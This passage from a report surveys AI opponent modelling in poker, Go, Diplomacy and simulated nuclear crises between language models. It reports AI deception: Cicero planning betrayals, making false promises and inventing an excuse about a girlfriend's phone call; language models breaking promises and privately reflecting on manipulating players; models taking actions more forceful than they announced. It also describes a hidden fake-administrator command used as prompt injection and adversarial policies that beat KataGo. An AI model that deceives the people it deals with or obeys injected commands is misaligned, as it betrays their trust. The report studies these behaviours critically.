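Li and Huang's program instead allows an expected loss up to a fixed limit. It begins with an equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions. Once the counts show that some action is clearly too common or too rare, the program builds a cautious opponent model and calculates a reply that hedges against errors in the model. It then calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against this reply, and plays the reply only if that amount is within the limit. An error in the opponent model can therefore reduce the program's profit but cannot push its expected loss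 above the limit.

Li and Huang tested the program in Leduc hold'em. Against one opponent with many small flaws, a hedged reply gained 46 percent as much as the most profitable reply and was only 6 percent as exploitable. A simpler method, which switched at random between equilibrium play and the most profitable reply, exceeded the limit by a factor of more than 13. In a larger version of the game, the program often failed to confirm any flaw in a short match. The main experiments lasted 800 hands, and the program did not first check for flaws until hand 40.

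### How weaker players beat superhuman Go programs

The guarantee applies to equilibrium strategies, not to strong players in general. Go has no hidden information, so a perfect strategy exists in principle, but the best programs only approximate one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

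These attackers win by leading KataGo into serious blunders that it would not make in ordinary games, even though they do not play Go well themselves. The same approach worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues also tested versions of KataGo that had been trained against this attack, and the underlying weakness remained.

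In this case, the weaker player had the better opponent model. Training an attacker takes many games, and a government can't replay a real crisis. But if it had a copy of its rival's decision aid, it could simulate as many crises as it liked. The rival could miss the weakness in its own tests. KataGo, for example, was superhuman against opponents who were trying to play good Go.

### Language models at the poker table

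General-purpose language models still lose to specialised poker programs. Results are usually given in *big blinds* per 100 hands, where a big blind is a bet that one player must make before seeing any cards. Strong professionals win about 5 per 100. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each model play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against a program that plays close to equilibrium, and adjusted the results for luck. GPT-5.3 did best, losing 16 big blinds per 100 hands, while the much older GPT-4 lost 136. A player who folded whenever possible would have lost 65.

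The best models of late 2026 broke even against equilibrium players in the small card games of Shadarevian and colleagues, but hold'em is a much larger game. Some of the errors that Provost and colleagues found had nothing to do with opponents. GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2 percent of hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit.

The models are probably easier to exploit than these losses suggest. The program that beat them does not adapt to its opponents, so it does not exploit a player who chooses a reasonable action too often or too rarely. For example, when an opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent would know when to fold.

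Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how close language models are to expert play. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that all eight models tested lost to equilibrium-based programs, though some beat weaker ones. In Leduc hold'em, GPT-4.1-mini won 60.5 chips from a program trained by trial and error but lost 24 to one trained by regret minimisation. Lin and colleagues concluded that models need outside help, and built a system in which the model consults a poker solver before acting.

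*PokerSkill*, by contrast, describes expert-level play without a solver. Its software classifies each situation, retrieves advice that experienced players wrote for that situation, and gives a language model a short list of sensible actions. Against the program that Provost and colleagues used, this cut GPT-5.5's losses from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands and Claude Opus 4.6's from 20.4 to 8.0. When the software followed the advice without a language model, it lost 13.2, the same as GPT-5.5 without the advice.

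Despite their contrasting titles, both studies found that the models did poorly alone and better with specialised help. Lin and colleagues used older models, such as GPT-4o and o4-mini, and only 100 games per pairing, so luck may explain many of the smaller differences. The models in *PokerSkill* were newer and played at least 5,000 hands, but they still lost. The paper's claim of expert-level play rests on their losing less than Slumbot, a former champion program, had lost to the same opponent in a separate match. For a government, this suggests that an aid's depth of reasoning may matter less than the expert knowledge built around it, but nobody would have the experience to write rules for a new kind of crisis.

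### Different games, different rankings

Language models have also played one another on a large scale. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, ran 900,000 hands of two-player hold'em among ten models that were leading in February 2026. Each pair played 20,000 hands, and every sequence of deals appeared twice with the cards swapped, which removed much of the luck. The models also played chess, where a higher rating means a stronger player:

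| Model | Poker, big blinds won per 100 hands | Chess rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.6 | 933 |
| o3 | 29.7 | 1009 |
| Grok 4 | 27.1 | 773 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6 | 236 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.8 | 189 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.5 | 1297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | 1325 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 | 632 |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 525 |

DeepSeek V3.2 came tenth at poker, losing 10.1. Gemini 3 Pro was the strongest at chess but eighth at poker. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash also came top in Werewolf, an eight-player game in which two secret werewolves try to avoid detection while the others discuss whom to eliminate. A government that chose its decision aid by its record in one kind of contest could easily get one that is weak in another kind.

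Poker rankings also depended on the opponent. Grok 4 won 90 percent of its matches against GPT-5 mini, but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. GPT-5 mini, which lost by far the most overall, won 65 percent of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2's large winnings came from other flawed players, so those winnings are not evidence that GPT-5.2 would be hard to exploit.

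Game Arena made it unusually easy to learn about an opponent. Models played in blocks of 100 hands and could read the full history of the block, including both players' cards from every earlier hand. A rival government, by contrast, does not reveal after each dispute whether it was bluffing. The win rates also combine general poker skill with any skill at adapting to opponents, so they do not measure how much the models gained from this history.

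### Reading an opponent and acting on it

How much a history helps a model depends on how the model uses it. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet play 100-hand sessions of hold'em. The sessions varied in whether the players could keep written notes between hands and whether they received advice on poker strategy. Each of the four combinations ran five times, giving 20 sessions and about 6,000 observations, each of one player in one hand.

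Players who could keep notes developed models of their opponents, often within 20 hands. Some wrote about higher-order beliefs, such as what an opponent now expected of them. Players with both notes and advice bluffed based on a prediction about a particular opponent in 18 percent of hands. Lin and Hou found no opponent models and no such bluffs in the sessions without notes. This may be partly because they measured both using written notes, which players in those sessions were not allowed to keep.

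The accuracy of the opponent models is less clear. Of the 56 descriptions of opponents that Lin and Hou checked, 55 percent got the direction right, which is statistically no better than guessing. Stronger descriptions did tend to be of opponents who played more unusually. Notes were also associated with a larger gap between the richest and poorest players, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The 6,000 observations all come from one model, with only five sessions per combination, so a small benefit would have been hard to detect.

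*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) scored models separately on reading an opponent and on acting on that reading. Seven models played 50 tournaments of 20 hands each. One score measured how differently a model played against different opponents. For another, a panel of other language models judged whether its written reasoning named an opponent's habit and adjusted to it. Grok 4 had the best combined score for reading opponents, but Claude Opus 4.6 won about four times as many chips. Singla and colleagues attribute Claude's success to having no serious weakness. With only 1,000 hands, the results give little evidence about why one model beat another. Grok 4's bluffing score, also the best, was based on six bluffs.

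Singla and colleagues also gave three models notes from earlier tournaments. GPT-5.4 won more with the notes, while Kimi K2 and Claude Opus 4.6 won less. Each comparison used only ten pairs of short sessions, and none of the differences was statistically significant. So neither experiment with notes shows that remembering an opponent improves results, even when a model writes convincingly about that opponent.

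*Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) more directly compares each action with the belief that should justify it. The researchers had three small open models play five games, including Kuhn and Leduc poker. At each decision, they asked the model for an action and then, in a separate query, for its beliefs about the opponent's hidden cards or position. The actions were best replies to the stated beliefs 39 to 53 percent of the time, compared with 36 to 38 percent expected by chance. When the researchers excluded cases in which a model never varied its action, two models beat chance by 17 to 19 percentage points and the third did slightly worse than chance.

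The two queries described the opponent differently, so a model may have acted on a different belief from the one it stated. Larger models may also do better. In Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek game, GPT-5.4 nearly always chose the right action when it knew what its opponent believed. Officials who read a decision aid's account of a rival should still check whether its recommendation follows from that account.

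### When the guarantees fail

An equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a player its equilibrium payoff when both sides can lose. In the earlier example of a bluffing defender, the challenger earns the same average payoff whether it attacks after half of all threats or after all of them. But if the challenger always attacks, a weak defender's average payoff falls from −1 to about −1.7, even though the defender keeps to its equilibrium strategy. The challenger can hurt the defender without lowering its own payoff, perhaps by mistake. A weak defender can guarantee itself −1 only by conceding every time.

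In a two-player zero-sum game with several equilibria, a player can follow any of them and keep the same guaranteed minimum average payoff. This may not hold in a crisis between states. If each state would give way when sure that the other would not, there is one equilibrium in which only the first state stands firm and another in which only the second does. When each state follows the equilibrium that favours it, both stand firm and they go to war.

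In poker, the value of each outcome is also known exactly. Li and Huang's program can limit its losses because it can list every possible action by the opponent and count the chips at the end. A decision aid has no complete list of a rival's possible actions, and it must estimate what each outcome is worth to its own government. An error in that estimate could make a dangerous strategy look safe.

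A guarantee about average results is also little comfort to a government that faces only one crisis. When Alice plays perfectly, Bob catches her bluffing in one hand out of eight, and she accepts this because she will play many more hands. If being caught bluffing leads to war, a government may not get another chance to recover its losses.

States face so few crises that it is also hard to tell good advice from good luck. After 150,000 hands against Slumbot, the program that Provost and colleagues used still had a margin of error on its win rate of about 4 big blinds per 100 hands, almost as large as a strong professional's advantage.

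## Diplomacy: negotiation and alliances among several players

Adding a third player removes the protection that equilibrium play gives in two-player poker. Suppose three people divide $90 by majority vote. An equal split gives each of them $30, but any two can vote to take $45 each, so no strategy guarantees anyone any money. Researchers use the seven-player board game Diplomacy to study how AI systems form alliances, make and break promises, and predict the behavior of people who may do the same.

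Each player controls a European power in the years before the First World War and starts with three or four armies and fleets. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain *supply centres*, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. Each turn, players first negotiate in private, and their promises are not binding. They then write orders for all their units and reveal them simultaneously. A unit can hold its position, move, help carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. Units usually need support to overcome resistance, so players make little progress alone.

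If nobody wins outright, a common scoring system gives each player a share based on the square of the number of centres they hold:

score of player *i* = *C*ᵢ² / (sum of *C*² over all players)

A player with 10 centres gets 51 percent if the other six have 4 each. Seven equally good players average 14.3 percent.

### An agent that knew only itself

Much of the early research used a version of the game without messages, in which players can communicate only through their moves. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a program, DipNet, on more than 150,000 human games. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, entirely through self-play, without human games. On each turn, DORA selects some promising orders for every player, estimates the resulting positions, and approximates an equilibrium using a form of regret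 minimisation, much as poker programs do.

This worked well in a two-player version of the game. DORA took 87 percent of the points in 26 games against top human players, or 78 percent after a correction for luck. But a program trained to exploit DORA beat it about nine times in ten.

With seven players, DORA's results depended on who else was playing. Bakhtin and colleagues placed a single copy of one agent among six copies of another. One of their opponents was SearchBot, an earlier program that starts from human play and looks one turn ahead:

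| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Version that started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Version that started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA easily beat a lone outsider but scored below an equal share when it was the outsider, even among agents trained by the same method. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that this is because the game has many incompatible equilibria. Suppose France and Germany each have an army next to a province that Italy holds with one unit. They can take it if one attacks and the other supports, but not if both attack or both support. Either country's attack can be part of an equilibrium, but an agent that has learned that France attacks will fail with a partner that has learned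 that Germany does.

DORA's strategy relied on the other players following conventions that it had developed by playing against copies of itself, and it had no way to detect that they did not. More computation of the same kind would not have solved this problem. Two governments could face a similar problem if each prepared for crises by running its decision aid against itself.

### Staying close to human play

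The remedy is to penalise strategies that differ too much from what people do. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, assume that each player maximises

*U*(π) = *u*(π) − λ *D*(π ‖ τ)

Here π is the player's strategy, a probability for each possible action, and *u*(π) is its expected payoff given what the others do. The *human policy* τ is the probability that a person would take each action, as predicted by a model trained to imitate human play. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all actions *a* of π(*a*) log[π(*a*)/τ(*a*)]. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The weight λ sets how much the divergence counts.

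If the other players' strategies are fixed, the best π makes each action's probability proportional to τ(*a*) × *e*^(*Q*(*a*)/λ), where *Q*(*a*) is the action's expected payoff. Suppose people choose a cautious order 90 percent of the time and a bold one 10 percent of the time, and the bold order's expected payoff is 0.1 higher. With λ = 1, the bold order's probability is 11 percent, close to the human rate. With λ = 0.1 it is 23 percent, and with λ = 0.01 it is almost 100 percent.

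The same formula therefore describes both people who follow habit and people who calculate. The agent Diplodocus treats the other players as a mixture of types with different values of λ, but uses a very low λ for its own moves. This resembles the cognitive hierarchy model, except that Diplodocus gets its anchor from records of human play rather than assuming one.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. Each agent played 50 games:

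| Agent | What it expects of other players | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | A mixture of habit and calculation | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | A mixture that includes stronger calculators | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Pure imitation of human games | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Its own conventions | 13% | 32 |

DORA chooses moves as if other players shared its conventions, but people don't. BRBot plays the best reply to the imitation model, which blunders more often than real people do, so its moves can depend on mistakes that people may not make. The tournament's standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points were too large to show that Diplodocus was better than BRBot or the best humans, though the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is hard to attribute to luck. Diplodocus did outscore BRBot in a separate test among programs, where its two versions scored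 28 and 29 percent and BRBot scored 18 percent.

Diplodocus stayed close to human play but could still play unconventionally. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a game in which Diplodocus moved into an Austrian home centre early on, which players would often regard as an act of war, yet finished in an extremely strong position.

### How Cicero negotiates

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, plays the full game and negotiates in English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, built it from a planning system and a fairly small language model, trained on records of 125,261 online games. About a third of these included messages. In each turn, Cicero works as follows:

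1. *It predicts every player's orders.* An imitation model estimates what a person in each position would do, given the board and the messages. Cicero then adjusts the estimates with the formula above, since players also want to do well. Because conversations are private, it bases its prediction for each player on what that player has discussed with it.
2. *It chooses a plan.* Cicero looks for the orders with the highest expected payoff against these predictions. A small penalty discourages orders that would be unlikely from a person who had had the same conversations.
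3. *It writes messages to fit the plan.* The language model receives Cicero's intended orders and a set of orders for the recipient. Cicero selects the latter by taking those the recipient is reasonably likely to play and choosing the ones that help Cicero most.
4. *It filters the messages.* Filters remove nonsense, messages that contradict the plan, and messages that would lower Cicero's expected payoff, for example by warning a victim of an attack.

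Cicero revises its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest version at the end of the turn. It predicts what a message's sender will do rather than labeling the message as true or false, and the prediction allows for how much the sender would gain by breaking a promise.

In one example, Cicero plays France and offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85 percent chance that the English fleet will withdraw, and pulls back its own. If England answers that it can't trust Cicero, Cicero predicts about a 90 percent chance that England will attack, and attacks. If England accepts on the condition that Cicero vacate two valuable provinces, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies in place in case the offer is a trick.

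Cicero played 40 games in an online league from August to October 2022. It scored 25.8 percent on average, compared with 12.4 percent for its 82 human opponents, and ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game. Players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn and did not know one of them was a program. The short turns may have helped hide its mistakes.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

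Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talks to. They trained the model that links messages to plans on conversations in which the players did not appear to be lying, and during play Cicero bases its messages on its actual plan for the turn. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, also argues in *AI Finds A Way* that Cicero generally did not lie and that this was good strategy.

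Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the game transcripts and disagreed. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England was convinced. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have just changed its mind, because it planned the betrayal before making the promise. In another game, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. It also explained a ten-minute technical failure by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

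Cicero's design can explain why both accounts are partly true. The planning system controls what Cicero says about its orders for the current turn. For later turns, the language model receives orders predicted by a model of human play, so a promise about the future may reflect what a person would say rather than what Cicero will do. Nothing strictly binds Cicero to earlier promises when it makes a new plan, and one filter is partly meant to stop it from revealing hostile plans. The filter for messages that contradict the plan caught only 65 percent of them in a small test. An agent whose messages mostly matched its plans when it sent them could therefore still badly mislead an ally.

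The transcripts in *AI Deception* are selected examples, so they do not show how often Cicero misled people. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured this in 24 new games, in which people knew they were playing against a program. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.8 percent of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.2 percent of their messages to Cicero and 1.5 percent of those to each other. These rates are rough because only about half of the cases the detection software flagged were real.

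People nevertheless suspected Cicero more. They marked 14 percent of its messages as lies, and 7 percent of other people's. They were also poor judges of one another. Of the 162 human messages they marked as lies, only five were lies by the sender's own account. If governments also distrust messages they believe software has written, a state that uses software to draft its assurances could lose credibility even when the assurances are true.

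People also reported lying more often to Cicero than to each other, in about 5 percent of messages compared with 2 percent. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people thought Cicero would not hold a grudge. That would have been a reasonable guess, since Cicero did not model how its conversations would affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

### Where Cicero's strength lay

Cicero was clearly the stronger player, winning 20 of these 24 games. But its advantage was smaller than that suggests, because it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every player had been equally good.

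Cicero's messages seem to have contributed little to its results. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games in which all seven players were copies of Cicero, but only three could send messages. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres, while sending useful messages instead of random ones added at most about 0.2, which could have been due to chance. Copies of the same program already share conventions, so messages might matter more among people.

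In the games with people, however, Cicero was not very persuasive. When it suggested a move that a person had not planned, the person adopted it 11 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent when the suggestion came from another person. Cicero's advantage came mainly from choosing better orders, so its success is weak evidence that an AI decision aid could persuade a rival government to make a concession.

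### Punishing broken agreements

Cicero's opponents could lie to it with little consequence. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when agents punish each other for breaking agreements. Their agents negotiate through formal contracts for the next turn rather than natural language. A contract either rules out attacks on each other or specifies every unit's orders. The agents simulate what would happen under many possible contracts to find one that benefits both sides.

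If contracts are binding, agents that can make them win up to 2.5 times as often as agents that cannot. If contracts are not binding, agents can gain by breaking them. The more capable cheater in these experiments assumes that its partner will keep the contract, then looks for its own best orders, whether or not the contract allows them. It wins two to three times as often as agents that always keep their contracts.

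Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. One kind of agent stops making agreements with a player who has broken one. The other, a *sanctioning agent*, actively works against the cheater for the rest of the game. It chooses orders to maximise

*V*ᵢ − α*V*ⱼ

where *V*ᵢ is its own chance of winning, *V*ⱼ is the cheater's, and α is the importance it gives to punishment. With α = 1, it will give up one percentage point of its own chances to cost the cheater more than one. Refusing further agreements reduced the gain from cheating, and sanctions reduced it more. When most players were sanctioning agents, the cheater won less often than they did.

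The researchers then let a cheating agent learn when to break its agreements. It keeps every agreement until the immediate gain is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. Against six sanctioning agents, this cheater kept at least 99.7 percent of its agreements. With the no-attack contracts, it first broke one, on average, on turn 82, in games that lasted about 101 turns. It won slightly more than half of the games in which it cheated, but it cheated so rarely that its overall win rate was less than 2 percent above that of the sanctioning agents.

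Punishment therefore kept the agents honest almost all the time, but an almost perfect record was weak evidence of what the cheater would do when the stakes were highest. A decision aid that estimated a rival's reliability from its past behaviour could mistakenly trust such a record. The arrangement was also not fully stable. Punishing a cheater sets back the agent that does it, so each agent has some reason to leave it to others, and an agent that punishes cheaters may also gain by cheating.

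### General-purpose language models

Cicero and Diplodocus were specialised systems. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets ordinary language models play the full game without special training. Each model played 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral Small, a small open model. OpenAI's o3 had the best average score, closely followed by Kimi K2, and larger models generally did better. The game engine rejected 6 to 14 percent of the models' orders as invalid. All of these models are now old.

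Duffy and colleagues also compared promises with orders in eight games for each of four models. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the fewest promises, 35 percent on average, and Kimi K2 the most, 51 percent. The rates depended heavily on the type of promise:

| Model | Not to interfere | Not to attack | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
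| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that the models understand which promises would limit them most. At least part of it has a simpler explanation. A player can keep a promise not to interfere by doing nothing, but a promise of support requires an order that exactly matches the partner's move. The researchers counted any failure to act as a broken promise, even if the model had only made a clerical error. Another language model identified the promises and judged whether they were kept, and its repeated judgements agreed only moderately well. The differences between models are more informative. If Kimi K2 had made the same mixture of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48 percent of them.

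Models also often fail to do what they announce in simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), their actions matched their signals about 70 percent of the time. A mismatch in either setting does not prove that the model meant to deceive when it made the announcement. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a different kind of evidence, some private diary entries in which models trained on Diplomacy reflect explicitly on manipulating the other players.

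Good relations with other players may have held back o3, the best player. Others stayed friendly to it even when it had a large army. On a scale that combines survival, territory and speed of victory, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points when players could not send messages, but by only 0.65 when they could, a lead that could have been luck. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies.

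Small changes in instructions had large effects. Devstral Small won three games out of ten as France, but nine out of ten when it was told to play much more aggressively. A government's model of a rival's decision aid, even if carefully researched, could therefore become outdated after the rival rewrote a few sentences of the aid's instructions.

The models were also open to manipulation. In one experiment, a model playing Turkey tried to win over six hostile players, all run by Mistral Small. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command hidden in a message improved relations 31 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for lies. The command exploited a weakness in how the software reads text, so a rival could use it without reasoning deeply about its target. Duffy and colleagues tested only one small model as the target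 and did not warn it about such commands.

*Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses a part of Cicero that estimates the value of positions to flag offers that are likely to be deceptive. Such a detector could help, because people in Wongkamjan and colleagues' games rarely spotted each other's lies. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares the tactics that people and models use in their messages and how these relate to success.

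### Differences from a crisis

Diplomacy players hide their intentions, but everyone can see every unit and knows that the others want supply centres. Players can therefore estimate how much another player would gain by breaking a promise, and such estimates are central to Cicero's predictions. In a crisis, a government would have to guess its rival's payoffs before it could make a similar estimate.

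The game also has no equivalent of a war that ruins every player. Whatever one player loses, others gain, and a failed attack may waste only a turn. Players' behaviour is therefore little guide to whether a threat of mutual destruction would deter them. They also expect to be betrayed at some point. Players in the league and tournament games were anonymous, so a broken promise could not damage their reputation in the next game. Kramár and colleagues suggest that repeated games against the same opponents could encourage more cooperation.

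The best Diplomacy agents learned how people play from at least tens of thousands of games. No government has a comparable record of crises. A government could train a model on a rival's behaviour in ordinary disputes, but leaders may act differently when war is close. If they do, keeping a decision aid's predictions close to the rival's ordinary behaviour would bias them.

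## Simulated crises between AI models

A simulated nuclear crisis can end in ruin for every player, unlike a game of Diplomacy. In some of these simulations, researchers have recorded what each AI model predicted, announced and then did. These records offer some evidence on whether a model benefits from predicting its opponent better, although most of the researchers mainly wanted to know how readily models escalate.

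The best-known early study is by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024). Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe its design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. AI models ran eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to nuclear attack. Each simulation began in a neutral situation, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. All of them escalated at first, with no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base was the most aggressive and the only one not trained on human ratings of its answers.

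Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and nuclear attacks were rare, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The models tested are now several generations old. In each run, a single model played all eight nations, so the study could not show what happens when one side reasons better than another.

### A crisis game with forecasts, signals and actions

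In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself.

The models led two invented powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads to State Beta's 347, while Beta has 140 army divisions to Alpha's 16. Payne's instructions describe Alpha's leader as cautious and Beta's as unpredictable and willing to take risks. Each turn has three phases:

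1. *Reflection.* The model assesses the situation, whether the rival keeps its word, and how well each side understands the other.
2. *Forecast.* It predicts the rival's next action and states its confidence.
3. *Decision.* It writes a public signal of what it intends to do and privately chooses an action, which need not match.

Both sides move at the same time. They choose from 30 actions, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. All-out conventional war scores 100 and a limited nuclear strike 450. The models receive descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

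The game's rules reward escalation. The side that takes the more forceful action gains territory in proportion to the difference, and a lead of five points wins the game. Fighting wears down both sides' forces, but the winner is whoever gains more territory. A side can win by destroying its rival's cities, and the game counts as mutual destruction only if both sides launch such an attack on the same turn. Winning therefore shows which model escalated more effectively, but not whether its country would have been better off with a settlement.

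### The reversal under deadlines

Nine games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, the side with more territory after 12 to 20 turns won, unless someone had already won outright. The table leaves out games between copies when counting wins:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
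| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Average forecast error, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Average bias, in points | 6 too high | 43 too low | 55 too high |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Actions more forceful than the signal | 18% | 10% | 24% |
| Actions less forceful than the signal | 11% | 15% | 26% |

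Between open-ended games and games with a deadline, Claude's win rate fell from 100 to 33 percent and GPT-5.2's rose from 0 to 75 percent. GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 points to 200. Claude won all three of its open-ended games against GPT-5.2 and lost all three with deadlines.

With so few games, a reversal as large as either model's would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time even if deadlines made no difference. The deadline games also used different scenarios, some of which gave the models stronger reasons to strike. In one, Payne told both sides that the rival was preparing a massive nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, the instructions said that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation.

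Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the rest of the scenario. He also mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario in which GPT-5.2 stayed restrained when no deadline was enforced. A comparison with those rounds would be more informative, but the paper lists no open-ended games in that scenario.

### Better forecasts did not decide the games

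Payne's main text attributes the average forecast errors of 85, 97 and 149 points to open-ended games, but the appendix gives the same numbers for the whole tournament. Because of this discrepancy, the averages cannot show whether forecasts became worse under deadlines. The significance of an error also depends on where it falls on the scale. An error of 85 points covers most of the range of conventional war, but is smaller than the step from threatening to destroy cities (850) to issuing a final warning (950).

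Claude made the most accurate forecasts, even though one of its two rivals was Gemini, the most erratic player. Gemini was the least accurate, despite facing the two more consistent models. GPT-5.2 was the only model that usually underestimated its rivals' aggression. Its underestimates averaged 43 points, which was smaller than the average for Claude or Gemini.

The accuracy of these forecasts does not explain who won. GPT-5.2 predicted almost as accurately as Claude but lost every open-ended game against another model. In one of them, it predicted that Claude might treat its restraint as weakness, but still did not escalate. Payne suggests that training on human ratings taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation, but acknowledges that outsiders cannot prove this. When GPT-5.2 began to win, the main change Payne documents is that it became more willing to escalate. The differences between the models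 in these games seem to come more from how readily they escalated than from how well they predicted each other.

### Signals as a source of reputation

The *signal-action gap* is the difference between the action a player announces and the action it takes. Claude's gap depended on the stakes. Its actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time when they scored below 200 points. Between 200 and 500 points, 70 percent of its actions were more forceful than announced, as were 60 percent of those above 500 points. Payne sees this as a deliberate strategy of building trust in minor matters and exploiting it in major ones. Rivals could see Claude's last five signals and actions but failed to adapt.

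Some of this gap may not have been deliberate. In Payne's game, an accident sometimes replaces a model's action with a more forceful one, and in at least one published example the recorded action is the replacement. Accidents happen only when an action reaches the nuclear part of the scale, where Claude's gap was also largest.

It is also unclear how a false signal could deceive anyone about the current turn. One appendix describes signals as communication within the turn, but according to another, the rival sees a signal only on the following turn, together with the action taken. If the second account is right, players can build or lose a reputation, but they cannot bluff the way a blockading state does when it announces a deadline.

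### Two misjudged opponents

In one open-ended game, GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude kept acting more forcefully than it had announced. It concluded that Claude either misjudged how others would interpret its moves or could not control its own escalation. Payne calls this projection, because GPT-5.2 valued consistency and mistook a deliberate strategy for incompetence. The deceived receiver in the ultimatum game also misinterpreted its opponent's behaviour.

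GPT-5.2 could form a better picture of its opponent. On turn 19 of a game in the same kind of scenario, it described Claude as a rival that would skip steps of escalation whenever that was to its advantage. Recognising this strategy was not enough, as GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games against Claude.

In games with deadlines, GPT-5.2's rivals made a different mistake by relying too heavily on its record of restraint. In one game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat on turn 18 (350 points) but launched only a conventional offensive (80). On turn 19, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's pattern of doing less than it said and forecast all-out conventional war (100). GPT-5.2 instead chose several battlefield nuclear strikes (725), which an accident turned into an attack on cities (1,000), and the game ended.

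Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation, but leaves open whether it did so intentionally. GPT-5.2's explanation gives little evidence that it planned to deceive Gemini. It described the strikes as a "matching move" against the nuclear attack it expected from Gemini, and as preparation for turn 20. It had also announced a 725-point action and chosen exactly that. Gemini's model of its opponent failed because GPT-5.2's behaviour changed, which can happen without an intention to deceive.

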